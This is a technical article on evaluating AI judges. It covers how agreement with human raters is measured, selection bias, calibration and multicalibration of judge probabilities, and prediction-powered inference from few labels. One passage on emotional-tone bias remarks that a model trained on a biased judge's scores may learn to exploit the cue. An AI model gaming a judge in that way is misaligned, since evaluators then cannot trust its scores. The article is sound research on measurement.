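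The commit-message data come from *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models*, in which Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) concluded that GPT-4 was "near human-level". They had correlated GPT-4's scores with the average of six people's ratings and found the result close to the correlations between pairs of people. The invented example has the same mismatch, because it compares the judge with an average but each person with another individual.

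### Three gaps

He and colleagues compare judges with people in three ways. In each, a positive gap means that people are ahead.

- Raw gap = alpha among people − alpha between the judge and the panel's median.
- Matched gap = alpha between a held-out person and the median of the other raters − alpha between the judge and the panel's median. Every rater takes a turn as the held-out person.
- Pairwise gap = average alpha between two people − average alpha between the judge and one person.

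The matched gap compares both the judge and the human raters with a median, while the pairwise gap compares both with individual raters. Many studies still report something like the raw gap. For instance, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* compares its judges' agreement with a label combined from five experts to the agreement between pairs of experts. Its conclusion probably still holds, because it also reports kappa between the judge and each individual expert, and those values (0.66 to 0.88) are similar to the ones between experts.

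For GPT-4's scores on why a change was made, the choice of gap matters a great deal:

| Human agreement | Messages | Raw gap | Matched gap | Pairwise gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (all six scores equal) | 85 | +0.42 | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| Partial (scores span one point) | 115 | +0.07 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| Low | 200 | −0.24 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| All messages | 400 | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.04 |

On the 200 contested messages, GPT-4's alpha with the median human rating was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among people. But a held-out person's alpha with the median of the other five was 0.57, so three quarters of GPT-4's lead came from comparing it with the median, which is easier to agree with than individual raters. The remaining lead of 0.06 is not statistically significant. Over all the messages, GPT-4 has a small lead in the raw comparison but a small deficit when the held-out person is also compared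 with the median.

### Removing the effect of selection

A matched baseline does not correct for how the items were chosen. The held-out person's rating helped determine each message's group, but GPT-4's score did not. He and colleagues therefore added two controls.

The split-panel control divides the six raters into two groups of three. One group's ratings decide which messages are contested, and the other group's ratings provide both the target and the human baseline. Averaged over all 20 ways of choosing the first group, GPT-4's lead on contested "why" messages fell to 0.03. In another check, five raters' ratings determined both which messages were contested and the median rating. GPT-4 and the sixth rater were each scored against that median. People were then ahead by 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.12. The pairwise gap of −0.07 was statistically significant, but that comparison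 uses the same ratings for sorting and scoring, so it isn't good evidence of a real advantage.

Summaries have only three raters, too few to divide, so the researchers used a human-only control. One rater plays the judge, and a summary counts as contested if the other two disagree. On contested summaries, GPT-4-turbo had led by 0.43 in both Java and Python when rating content adequacy (how well a summary covers the code), and matching the baseline had made almost no difference. In the control, a person in the judge's role led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 when scored against the same two raters on the same summaries, so its apparently superhuman result was slightly worse than what an ordinary rater would have achieved.

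Selecting items because the human raters agreed on them also exaggerates judges' failures on those items. When only five raters' ratings were used to select the high-agreement commit messages, the sixth rater's alpha with those five was 0.93 for what had changed and 0.76 for why, rather than 1.00. GPT-4 still did significantly worse than the sixth rater. For readability, however, Mistral Large's shortfall on high-agreement code fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

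Items where human raters agree can still reveal a real weakness in a judge if its score on them is low in itself, not just lower than the humans' perfect score. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when users contradict them. A judge and a person labelled what became of the model's original claim, and their kappa was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two people. But where both people chose the same one of four labels, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. Selecting items where people agree can't explain this low match, because it tends to raise a judge's match with the human label. The judge mainly confused fine distinctions, since its match rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the labels into two, for keeping or dropping the claim.

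The safest results from He and colleagues are those for all items together, which involved no selection. People did better than the original judges in all nine comparisons, by matched gaps of 0.03 to 0.30, and the pairwise gap was clearly above zero for all but readability.

### Newer judges

The original judges were old by 2026, so the researchers also ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The table gives each judge's alpha over all items with the panel's median, and a held-out person's alpha with the median of the rest of the panel.

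| Criterion | Held-out person | Original judge | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Content adequacy, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
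| Fluency, Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit message: what | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message: why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

All three models were significantly below the human baseline on every criterion. Opus 4.8 beat the original judge on four of the nine criteria, and the other two models did so on two each. On contested "why" messages, the three models scored 0.50 to 0.56, which exceeds the 0.40 among people but not the held-out person's 0.57.

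Judges may still be improving despite these results. The newer models used prompts written for the older ones, and the original studies picked their best judge using this same data, which slightly favours that judge. Alpha is also lower when a judge uses the scale differently from people, even if it ranks the items well. This may explain the result for conciseness in Java, where the newer models' scores were further from people's than random scores would have been.

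One system, CodeVisionary, did beat a held-out person on readability, reaching 0.52 against the person's 0.40. It has several AI agents score an item and then negotiate. Its lead was significant when the other eight raters set the target. People agree so little about readability that a single rater is a weak baseline, and a negotiated score may do better mainly because it is less erratic. CodeVisionary reached only 0.37 on why a change was made, where the person reached 0.78.

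### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Comparing many judges group by group is unwieldy, so He and colleagues propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). For each item, let C be the average distance between two people's ratings, D the average distance between the judge and a person, and R the average distance between a random scorer and a person. The random scorer draws its ratings in the proportions that people used across the benchmark. Then:

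w = R − C, or 0 if that is negative

HCA = Σ w × (R − D) / Σ w × (R − C)

A judge no better than the random scorer gets 0, and one as close to people as they are to one another gets 1. In the researchers' example, people use each score from 1 to 5 equally often:

| Human ratings | C | R | Weight | Judge's score | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
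| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Any | Not needed |

The judge's HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67), or 0.60. The third item drops out because people agreed on it less than random scorers would. On the "why" of commit messages, the contested half of the items gets 17% of the weight. GPT-4 scores higher than Opus 4.8 on the "why" (0.87 to 0.76) but lower on what had changed (0.75 to 0.79).

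HCA works for ranking judges, because every judge is scored with the same weights and denominator. It is less suited to deciding whether a judge is as good as a person, because the ratings that set the weights also set the human ceiling. In the invented example with three people, suppose passes and fails are equally common. The split items get no weight. On the unanimous items, C is 0, R is 0.5 and D is 0.21, so the judge's HCA is (0.5 − 0.21) / 0.5 = 0.58, although it is exactly as accurate as the people. The bias should be smaller with larger panels and with items that really differ in difficulty. But GPT-4-turbo's scores of 0.29 to 0.66 on summaries, which had only three raters each, probably understate how close it came to a typical person.

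Someone who wants to know whether a judge can replace a person doesn't need to select items. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposed a statistical test that holds out each human rater in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining raters about as well as that person does. The test requires the same people to rate every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one at random with the model's, and checks whether alpha falls. By default, the model passes if the data rule out a rise of more than 10% in disagreement. If alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.56.

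Across 20 data sets and 18 models, 71 of 201 combinations passed (35%). The share rose to 47% when each model used the best of five prompting methods for it, though trying five methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Results depended mostly on the task. A judge could pass while consistently disagreeing with a minority of the raters.

### Fourteen annotation studies

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, are more favourable to the models. They repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a passage concerns gun control. The three researchers and 13 language models followed the same written instructions to label 100 texts from each study.

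Models agreed less with people in the studies where people agreed less with each other. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, alpha among people averaged 0.61, and every model except the old and small Mistral 7B had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with people. In the other seven, alpha averaged 0.28 among people and 0.29 to 0.44 between those models and people. Rare labels may explain some of both drops, because they lower alpha as they do kappa. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and alpha among people was below 0.45 even though they agreed on more than 85% of texts.

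A second analysis avoids both that problem and the selection problem. The researchers used two people's labels to classify each text as clear or ambiguous, then compared each model with the third person. In the higher-agreement studies, the models matched that person on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the invented example, where all items are equally hard, a judge would match the third person 68% of the time whether or not the other two agreed. The 23-point drop is therefore good evidence that some texts really are harder to label, for models as well as people.

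Nakamura and colleagues compared models with individual raters, so the parity they found does not come from an easier target. They also found that replacing individual labels with the majority of three raised the models' alpha by 0.08 on average. For commit messages, a held-out person's agreement rises by almost the same amount when that person is compared with a median instead of another individual, by 0.08 for what changed and 0.09 for why.

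Models matched people here and not in software engineering partly because a yes-or-no label under written rules leaves less room for personal standards than a quality score from 1 to 5. The human baseline was also lower than it might have been, because the three coders had no training or trial round and did not discuss difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. Their evidence supports replacing an untrained coder more strongly than replacing a trained one.

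Disagreement can also come from the instructions. When researchers rewrote the rules for one study, with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, alpha among people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Alpha for several recent models rose to between 0.54 and 0.64, while two small models got worse. Many texts that would have counted as contested under the old rules no longer did, so whether an item is contested depends as much on the rubric as on the item.

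### Which splits are safe

The underlying mistake is using the same data to choose cases and then to test them, which statisticians call circular analysis or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from neuroscience, in which researchers sort neurons by their activity before a treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active. Some of those neurons were quiet only by chance, so they would have become more active even without the treatment.

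A blanket rule against using data twice would be too strict, as *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues. It quotes a narrower condition from Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues, that reuse invalidates a test when the test statistic is not independent of the selection under the null hypothesis. For AI judges, a split is therefore safe for a comparison if the analyst fixes it without using any of the ratings being compared. If human ratings alone decided which commit messages were contested, comparing GPT-4 with Opus 4.8 on those messages is fair in this respect, but comparing either model with those human raters is not.

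Splitting by domain, language, source prompt or length passes the test, because these are known before anyone rates an answer. Such splits can still mislead through confounding or small samples, as already described, but they don't lower one side's agreement by construction. Splitting by whether the judge contradicted the human label fails the test most obviously, because it selects the judge's errors.

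Splitting items by human disagreement is safe when the raters who measure the disagreement are left out of the rest of the analysis, as in the split-panel control and the comparison with a third coder. This leaves fewer raters for the rest of the analysis. Two or three raters can also sort items only roughly, so the difference between easy and hard items will look smaller than it is.

Items can instead be sorted by how much models disagree about them. Nakamura and colleagues asked subject experts to label 20 texts from each of two studies, choosing the half on which 13 models agreed most and the half on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second. Their labels played no part in choosing the texts, so the selection did not create the drop, although the sample is small. The same split would be unsafe for measuring how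 well the 13 models agree among themselves, because their agreement determined it. A single judge's uncertainty is a weaker guide to human disagreement. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the spread of a judge's possible scores correlated only weakly with human disagreement on MT-Bench, and not at all on some criteria in another data set.

Sorting items by how much other models disagree also helps once a judge is in use. He et al. recommend keeping human review for contested items, but most of the answers a deployed judge scores have no human ratings to show which ones people would dispute. Evaluators can instead measure disagreement among several other models on every answer and send the doubtful ones to a person.

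## Calibrating a judge overall and within groups

If a judge gives an accurate probability with each verdict, a company can send the doubtful verdicts to a person. A judge is calibrated if people agree with 70% of the verdicts to which it gives a probability of 0.7, 90% of those to which it gives 0.9, and so on.

A judge can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated in every domain. Suppose a judge reports 70% confidence in every verdict, and people agree with 90% of its verdicts on coding and 50% of its verdicts on writing. If the two domains are equally large, people agree with 70% of the verdicts overall, so the judge is perfectly calibrated in the pool, even though it is 20 points underconfident on coding and 20 points overconfident on writing. The two errors cancel only because the domains are equally large. If 80% of the verdicts were on coding, people would agree with 82% overall.

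Something similar happened when Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested the model Perplexity Decider as a judge. On 439 pairs of answers to general requests, its average stated probability was 82%, but it picked the better answer 75% of the time. On 533 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions, its average stated probability was 94% and its accuracy was 99%. Pooling the two sets gives an average probability of about 89% and an accuracy of about 88%.

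### One curve, or one for each domain

The usual remedy is to use items with human labels to fit a single curve that converts each stated probability into a corrected one. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the stated probability, log(p / (1 − p)), by a constant. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another.

A single curve can't correct the invented judge, because it maps every 0.7 to the same value. It could help Perplexity Decider a little, since that model tends to state higher probabilities on the mathematics and science questions. A curve that raised high probabilities and lowered mid-range ones would correct part of the error in both sets. In general, one curve can correct differences between domains only to the extent that the stated probability indicates the domain.

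Separate curves for each domain solve the invented case, turning 0.7 into 0.9 for coding and 0.5 for writing. These values stay right whatever the mix of coding and writing, as long as the judge behaves the same way within each domain. If a company sends every verdict below 0.8 to a person, people would review all of the original judge's verdicts but only the writing verdicts after correction.

Calibrating a judge separately within each group requires many labels. Estimating one point on a calibration curve to within 10 percentage points can take almost 100 labelled items, so a five-point curve with no assumed shape may need 500 in every domain. Platt scaling needs fewer because it fits only two parameters. Overlapping groups are a harder problem. The same answer can be about coding, longer than its rival and written by a model from the judge's own family, and each of those groups may need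 a different correction.

### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for calibrating predictions within overlapping groups, motivated by fairness. A lender's model can be calibrated for a poor community while giving everyone in it the same low probability of repaying, which hurts the members who would repay. A judge that assigns 0.9 confidence to every coding verdict has the same weakness. It is calibrated for coding if 90% of those verdicts are right, but its confidence scores can't help anyone find the 10% that are wrong.

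The definition of multicalibration starts with a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. A predictor is α-multicalibrated if, for every group and every value v, the items in the group that receive the prediction v have an average true probability within α of v. The formal version allows exceptions for a small fraction of items with rare predicted values.

The algorithm works by repeated correction:

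1. Round the predictions to a grid, so that enough items share each value.
2. For each group and value, compare the value with the share of those items on which people agreed with the judge.
3. If a gap exceeds the tolerance, shift the predictions for exactly those items by the gap, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Sort the items by their new values and repeat until no gap exceeds the tolerance.

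Suppose the invented judge has given verdicts on 100 coding answers (80 long, 20 short) and 100 writing answers (20 long, 80 short). People agree with 90% of the coding verdicts and 50% of the writing verdicts, regardless of length. The groups are coding, writing, long and short, and the algorithm happens to check length first. The last column gives the average squared gap between the prediction and the true rate of agreement. This average starts at 0.040.

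| Step | Items corrected | Old value | New value | Squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long answers at 0.70 (100) | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.033 |
| 2 | Short answers at 0.70 (100) | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.026 |
| 3 | Coding answers at 0.82 (80) | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.023 |
| 4 | Writing answers at 0.82 (20) | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.013 |
| 5 | Coding answers at 0.58 (20) | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 6 | Writing answers at 0.58 (80) | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0 |

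Correcting one group can make another less well calibrated. Step 1 moves the 20 long writing answers from 0.70 to 0.82, further from their true rate of 0.50. After step 2, both length groups are calibrated. Step 3 then moves the coding answers off 0.82, so the only long answers left at that value are the 20 writing answers. Because their true rate is 0.50, the long group is no longer calibrated until step 4 corrects it.

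The corrections can't cycle, because each one reduces the squared error. Shifting a set of items by their average gap g reduces the error by g² times the set's share of all items, which in step 3 is 0.08² × 0.4, or about 0.003. The error can't fall below zero, so if groups have a minimum size, the number of corrections is limited. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) uses the fact that such a limit still holds when the collection of groups changes partway through. A developer who discovers a new bias can therefore add a group for it and continue making corrections.

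The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection, not their combinations, unless those are added too. Suppose there are equal numbers of long and short coding and writing answers, and people agree with 90% of verdicts on long coding and short writing answers but only 50% on short coding and long writing answers. A judge that always reports 0.7 confidence is then calibrated for coding, writing, long answers and short answers, but it is off by 20 points in every combination, because the errors cancel within each group.

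Each correction changes which items share a value, so later checks depend on the results of earlier ones. Running them all on the same labels risks correcting noise, another case of choosing and testing with the same data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk with techniques from data privacy. They also prove that multicalibrating an existing predictor raises its average squared error by less than 6α, if at all, and that large changes to its predictions improve it.

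### Turning a judge's biases into groups

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea to AI judges that compare two answers and state the probability that people will prefer the first. Its method, CaLLM, corrects that probability afterwards without changing the judge.

Position is hard to treat as a group because every comparison has both a first and a second answer. CaLLM's evaluation solves this by labelling the answers A and B in alphabetical order of their models' names. It then puts comparisons in which A appeared first in one group and those in which A appeared second in another. Three more groups record whether A was longer than, as long as, or shorter than B. Another four record whether a model from the judge's family wrote A, B, both or neither.

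A group's bias is the largest gap between the average stated probability and the share of human votes in any band of stated probabilities. If people also prefer long answers, their votes reflect that preference, so the correction, unlike the length-controlled win rate, removes only the judge's excess preference for length.

CaLLM can be used without specifying the groups. Its inputs are the judge's stated probability and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. To make the summary, the researchers subtract one answer's embedding (the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text) from the other's and keep between 4 and 32 main components of the difference. A program called MCGrad then uses decision trees to search for sets of comparisons where the probabilities are too high or too low, and corrects those probabilities.

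The paper proves a ceiling on the bias that remains in any group. It adds three terms and divides by the share of all comparisons that fall in the group and the band:

- the calibration error that the algorithm left uncorrected;
- the judge's error that the summary misses, multiplied by the part of group membership that the summary misses;
- the inaccuracy with which the available functions pick out the group, multiplied by the systematic error still visible in the summary.

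Because the two quantities are multiplied, a summary does no harm in a group if it captures either the judge's errors there or the group membership. For the invented judge, a summary that doesn't reveal the domain captures neither. The error it misses has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the group membership it misses has a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying them gives 0.1, and dividing by coding's share of one half gives 0.2, which is exactly the judge's error on coding.

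Naming a group means adding its label to the summary. The summary then fully determines membership, so both products are zero and only the leftover calibration error remains. That error is still divided by the group's share of the comparisons, so a leftover of 0.001 becomes an error of up to 5 percentage points in a group with 2% of the comparisons.

Correcting a judge's probabilities can also make its verdicts more accurate, but only if some probabilities cross 0.5. Suppose CaLLM reverses 10% of the verdicts and assigns the new verdicts an average probability of 0.65. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the old verdicts on the same items were right about 35% of the time, so accuracy rises by 0.1 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 3 percentage points, less an allowance for remaining calibration error. This estimate holds only if the correction also treats the judge's original choices, first answer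 or second, as groups. Otherwise, the probabilities might be accurate on average but not for the reversed verdicts.

### Before and after correction

The experiments used five datasets. In four of them, people recorded which answer they preferred or found more helpful. In the fifth, RewardBench, the labels record manually verified correctness. The judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers fitted each method on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, keeping all comparisons with the same prompt in the same part of the split.

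The error for a group is measured by sorting its comparisons by stated probability and keeping a running total of the human label (1 or 0) minus the probability. The error is the range of that total as a percentage of the number of comparisons. The table gives the error for the worst length group and the worst position group.

| Dataset and comparisons | Bias | Raw judge | One Platt curve | CaLLM | CaLLM, groups named |
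|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (73,900) | Length | 22.5 | 18.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Position | 12.3 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (53,800) | Length | 16.2 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Position | 16.1 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| PPE (10,200) | Length | 16.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| PPE | Position | 15.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| RewardBench (3,000) | Length | 13.1 | 10.3 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
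| RewardBench | Position | 7.4 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| MT-Bench (709) | Length | 16.2 | 18.5 | 13.5 | 12.3 |
| MT-Bench | Position | 15.9 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 12.5 |

The paper mainly compares CaLLM with four methods aimed at particular biases. BPC asks the judge about the answers in both orders and averages the results, PORTIA interleaves the two answers in one prompt, CalibraEval learns a mapping that removes the preference for a position, and LenControl is the length adjustment from AlpacaEval. CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset and bias. Unlike CaLLM, these methods were not designed to learn from human votes, so the single Platt curve, which does learn from them, is a fairer comparison.

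CaLLM's advantage on position is much smaller against a single curve than against the raw judge. On the Arena data, the single curve cut the position error from 16.1 to 5.2, and CaLLM cut it to 3.7. The raw judge's error was also 16.1 for model family and for a set of 1,000 groups unrelated to position or family. The most likely explanation is that most of the "position bias" and "family bias" in the raw figures was overconfidence across all groups.

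Length is different because a single calibration curve barely helped on PKU-SafeRLHF, while CaLLM removed three quarters of the error. CaLLM also did much better than the curve on every other dataset except perhaps MT-Bench. This is good evidence that some errors need to be corrected within groups.

The pattern is similar for accuracy. CaLLM raised it by 4.6 points on average, for example from 63% to 69% on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 86% to 93% on RewardBench. A single Platt curve raised it by about 1.4 points, so roughly 3 points came from CaLLM's finer corrections. On log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, the raw judge scored 0.73 to 0.76 on the three largest datasets, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by always predicting 0.5. A single curve achieved about two thirds of CaLLM's improvement in log loss.

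Naming the groups helped most with length, cutting the error by 43% to 49% on the three largest datasets. It hardly changed the results for family, which could already be predicted from the summary with about 98% accuracy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, position could be predicted from the summary no better than chance, yet CaLLM still cut the position error from 12.3 to 2.8. This fits the theory, under which identifying the group is not essential. With a second judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, CaLLM had the lowest error in 10 of 12 combinations.

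The paper finds no strong evidence of remaining bias in 12 of the 14 cases, but its test is lenient. It counts an error as bias only if it exceeds 4.71 units of sampling noise, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.00001. At the usual 5% level, the cut-off for one group would be about 2.5 units, and only four of the 14 cases fall below it. Three of those are on MT-Bench, where the raw judge's errors were only 2.2 to 2.9 units. MT-Bench has too few comparisons to show either that the raw judge was biased or that calibration removed the bias.

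### Calibrated and still biased

Perplexity Decider is a typed decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer in one pass and writes no text. Such models are far cheaper than ordinary judges, and one vendor advertises calibrated probabilities as an advantage. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them with edits from CALM, an older judge-bias benchmark unrelated to CaLLM. They counted a bias when an edit clearly caused the wrong reaction on more than 5% of prompts, beyond what chance would produce.

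Each model showed bias in three to eight of the 12 tests. All eight models were affected by the order of the answers and by emotional tone. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut the typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. GPT-4-Turbo wrote these versions and may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

Better-calibrated models were not consistently less biased. On the general requests, the average gap between stated probability and accuracy ranged from 0.07 for the two best-calibrated models to 0.25 for Solar Decide, which was 90% sure on average and right 67% of the time. Across the eight models, the rank correlations between calibration measures and average bias ranged from −0.36 to 0.40, and the sign depended on the data. With only eight models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be significant,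 so these results can't rule out a moderate link.

A strong link seems unlikely because the researchers measured calibration on the original answers, few of which contained the cues they later added. If 2% of answers contain a cue that lowers accuracy from 90% to 40%, overall accuracy drops by only one percentage point, which will barely affect a calibration check.

How often edits reversed a model's high-probability verdicts depended on the type of edit. In most tests, edits reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a stated probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. Sending close calls to a second judge would therefore catch many of the errors. But giving the better answer an emotional tone reversed about half of the verdicts above 0.9, and adding an invented citation to it reversed 14%.

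Multicalibration would not necessarily remove these biases, even if tone were used to define the groups. Suppose people prefer a calm answer to an emotional one 80% of the time, because emotional answers in the data tend to be worse. A judge that gives every calm answer in such pairs 0.8 is calibrated for that group, but it will also reject an excellent answer if adding a few exclamation marks makes it emotional. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* acknowledges that its method corrects discrepancies without establishing whether the attribute influences the judge. That is enough for forecasting human votes, but not for training a model on the judge's scores, because the model may learn to exploit the cue.

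Asking the judge in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes position bias by construction and needs no labels. For the typed decision models, this doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. CaLLM's experiments include such averaging but don't fit a calibration curve afterwards. Averaging and then fitting a curve might correct position bias as well as CaLLM does, with much less work.

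### Labels, unnamed groups and changing data

The number of labels that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove sufficient grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so 1,000 groups need only three times as many as 10. The number grows much faster as the tolerance tightens. Halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45, while halving the share of the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8. These are worst-case guarantees, and real data may need far fewer labels.

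In practice, small groups still have too little data. Four fifths of the PPE data is about 8,200 comparisons. A group with 2% of them has 163, or about 33 in each of five probability bands, which gives a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points. Fitting a separate curve for every combination of CaLLM's position, length and family groups would require 24 curves, with about 30 MT-Bench comparisons for each.

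CaLLM's results on the 1,000 unnamed groups are encouraging. It reduced the worst error from 16.1 to 3.3 on the Arena data, though only from 21.7 to 18.8 on MT-Bench. However, these groups are based on embeddings of the prompts and answers, so they resemble the information available to CaLLM. Both the correction and the test would miss a bias that the embeddings don't reflect.

Domain may be one of the harder groups for CaLLM to detect on its own, because it subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. This suppresses what the answers share, and two answers to the same prompt usually share a subject. Anyone worried about errors by domain should probably specify the domains. The paper neither tried this nor fit a curve for each domain. Its closest test sorted comparisons into up to 20 clusters of similar texts and corrected each cluster. On length, these corrections did little better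 than a single curve for all comparisons, but the paper did not report whether they reduced errors by domain.

A correction fitted within each group, like the separate curves for coding and writing, still works when the mix of groups changes, but not when the judge's behavior inside a group changes. Kev, another typed decision model, gave an average probability of 79% on the mathematics and science questions, where it was right 99% of the time, and 71% on the general requests, where it was right 65% of the time. A curve fitted to the first set would raise probabilities that were already too high on the second.

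CaLLM's experiments used different prompts for fitting and testing but allowed the same answering models in both, so they can't show how well the correction would work on a new model with a different style. Changing the judge is even riskier. Lukassen and colleagues warn that a stated confidence of 0.8 means different things for different models, so a company that switches judges has to collect new labels and refit its corrections and cut-offs.

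## Estimating performance by slice from few human labels

Precise figures for 20 slices can take 20,000 human labels, which few evaluators will pay for. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an AI judge to make a small number of labels go further. The judge scores a large set of answers, people score a small random sample, and the evaluator uses that sample to correct the judge's average:

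estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled answers

The result estimates the average score that people would have given to all the answers. According to Kawano, Li and Parker's *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator.

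Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 chatbot answers. The judge and a human rater then both check another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same traffic. Both pass 136, only the judge passes 26, only the human passes 4, and both fail 34. The human therefore passes 70% and the judge 81%. The average difference, human minus judge, is −0.11, so the PPI estimate is 0.80 − 0.11 = 0.69. The human labels alone would give 0.70. The PPI estimate is slightly lower because the judge passed a larger share of the 200 answers than of the 10,000, which suggests that the sample was a little better than average.

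The variance of the estimate, which Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, derive, is:

variance = variance of judge's scores / number of unlabelled answers + variance of (human − judge) / number of labelled answers

In the example, the variance of the PPI estimate is 0.16 / 10,000 + 0.138 / 200, which gives a 95% margin of error of 5.2 points. The 200 human labels alone give a margin of 6.4 points, and it would take about 300 labels to match PPI. The judge's uncorrected average has a margin of only 0.8 points but is about 11 points too high.

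*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for pass-or-fail labels, prediction-powered inference (PPI) is unbiased at any sample size, no matter how inaccurate the judge is. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends PPI to search results, where people label individual documents but the evaluator wants a score for each query.

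### When the judge adds noise

The PPI estimate is unbiased, but it is more precise than an estimate from the labels alone only if the differences between human and judge scores vary less than the human scores do. In the example, the variance is 0.138 for the differences and 0.21 for the human scores. If the judge had agreed with the human on 75% of answers instead of 85%, with the same average difference, the variance of the differences would have been 0.238, and the evaluator would have done better to use the labels alone.

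A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With the best λ and plenty of unlabelled answers, the variance of the estimate is 1 − r² times what it would be using the human labels alone, where r is the correlation between judge and human. A correlation of 0.7 therefore reduces the number of human labels needed for the same precision by about half, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%.

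How many labels a judge saves depends on its correlation with human scores among the answers being averaged. The invented scores in the first section had a pooled correlation of 0.80 but no correlation within coding or within writing, so that judge would save no labels in estimating the average coding score. Li and Ignatiadis also point out a limit that applies even to a perfect predictor. If people would score the same answer differently, no judge can predict that variation, and only more labels will average it out.

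### Correcting within each slice

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, correct the judge separately in each slice and then combine the results:

estimate = Σ w × (judge's average in the slice + average of human − judge in the slice)

Here w is the slice's share of the mix, and each slice can have its own λ. If every slice uses the same λ and labels are allocated in proportion to the mix, the stratified estimate provably has a large-sample variance no greater than ordinary PPI's. The two variances are equal only if neither the average human score nor the average judge score differs between slices.

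When unlabelled answers are plentiful and λ is 1, the gain from correcting by slice depends on how much the judge's mean error differs between slices. The invented judge over-scored coding by 0.16 and under-scored writing by 0.11. Suppose the two domains are equally large and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each. The variance of the errors is then 0.058 across both domains together and 0.040 within each, so correcting by slice needs 31% fewer labels for the same precision. Without slices, a random sample that happens to contain extra coding answers makes the correction too large.

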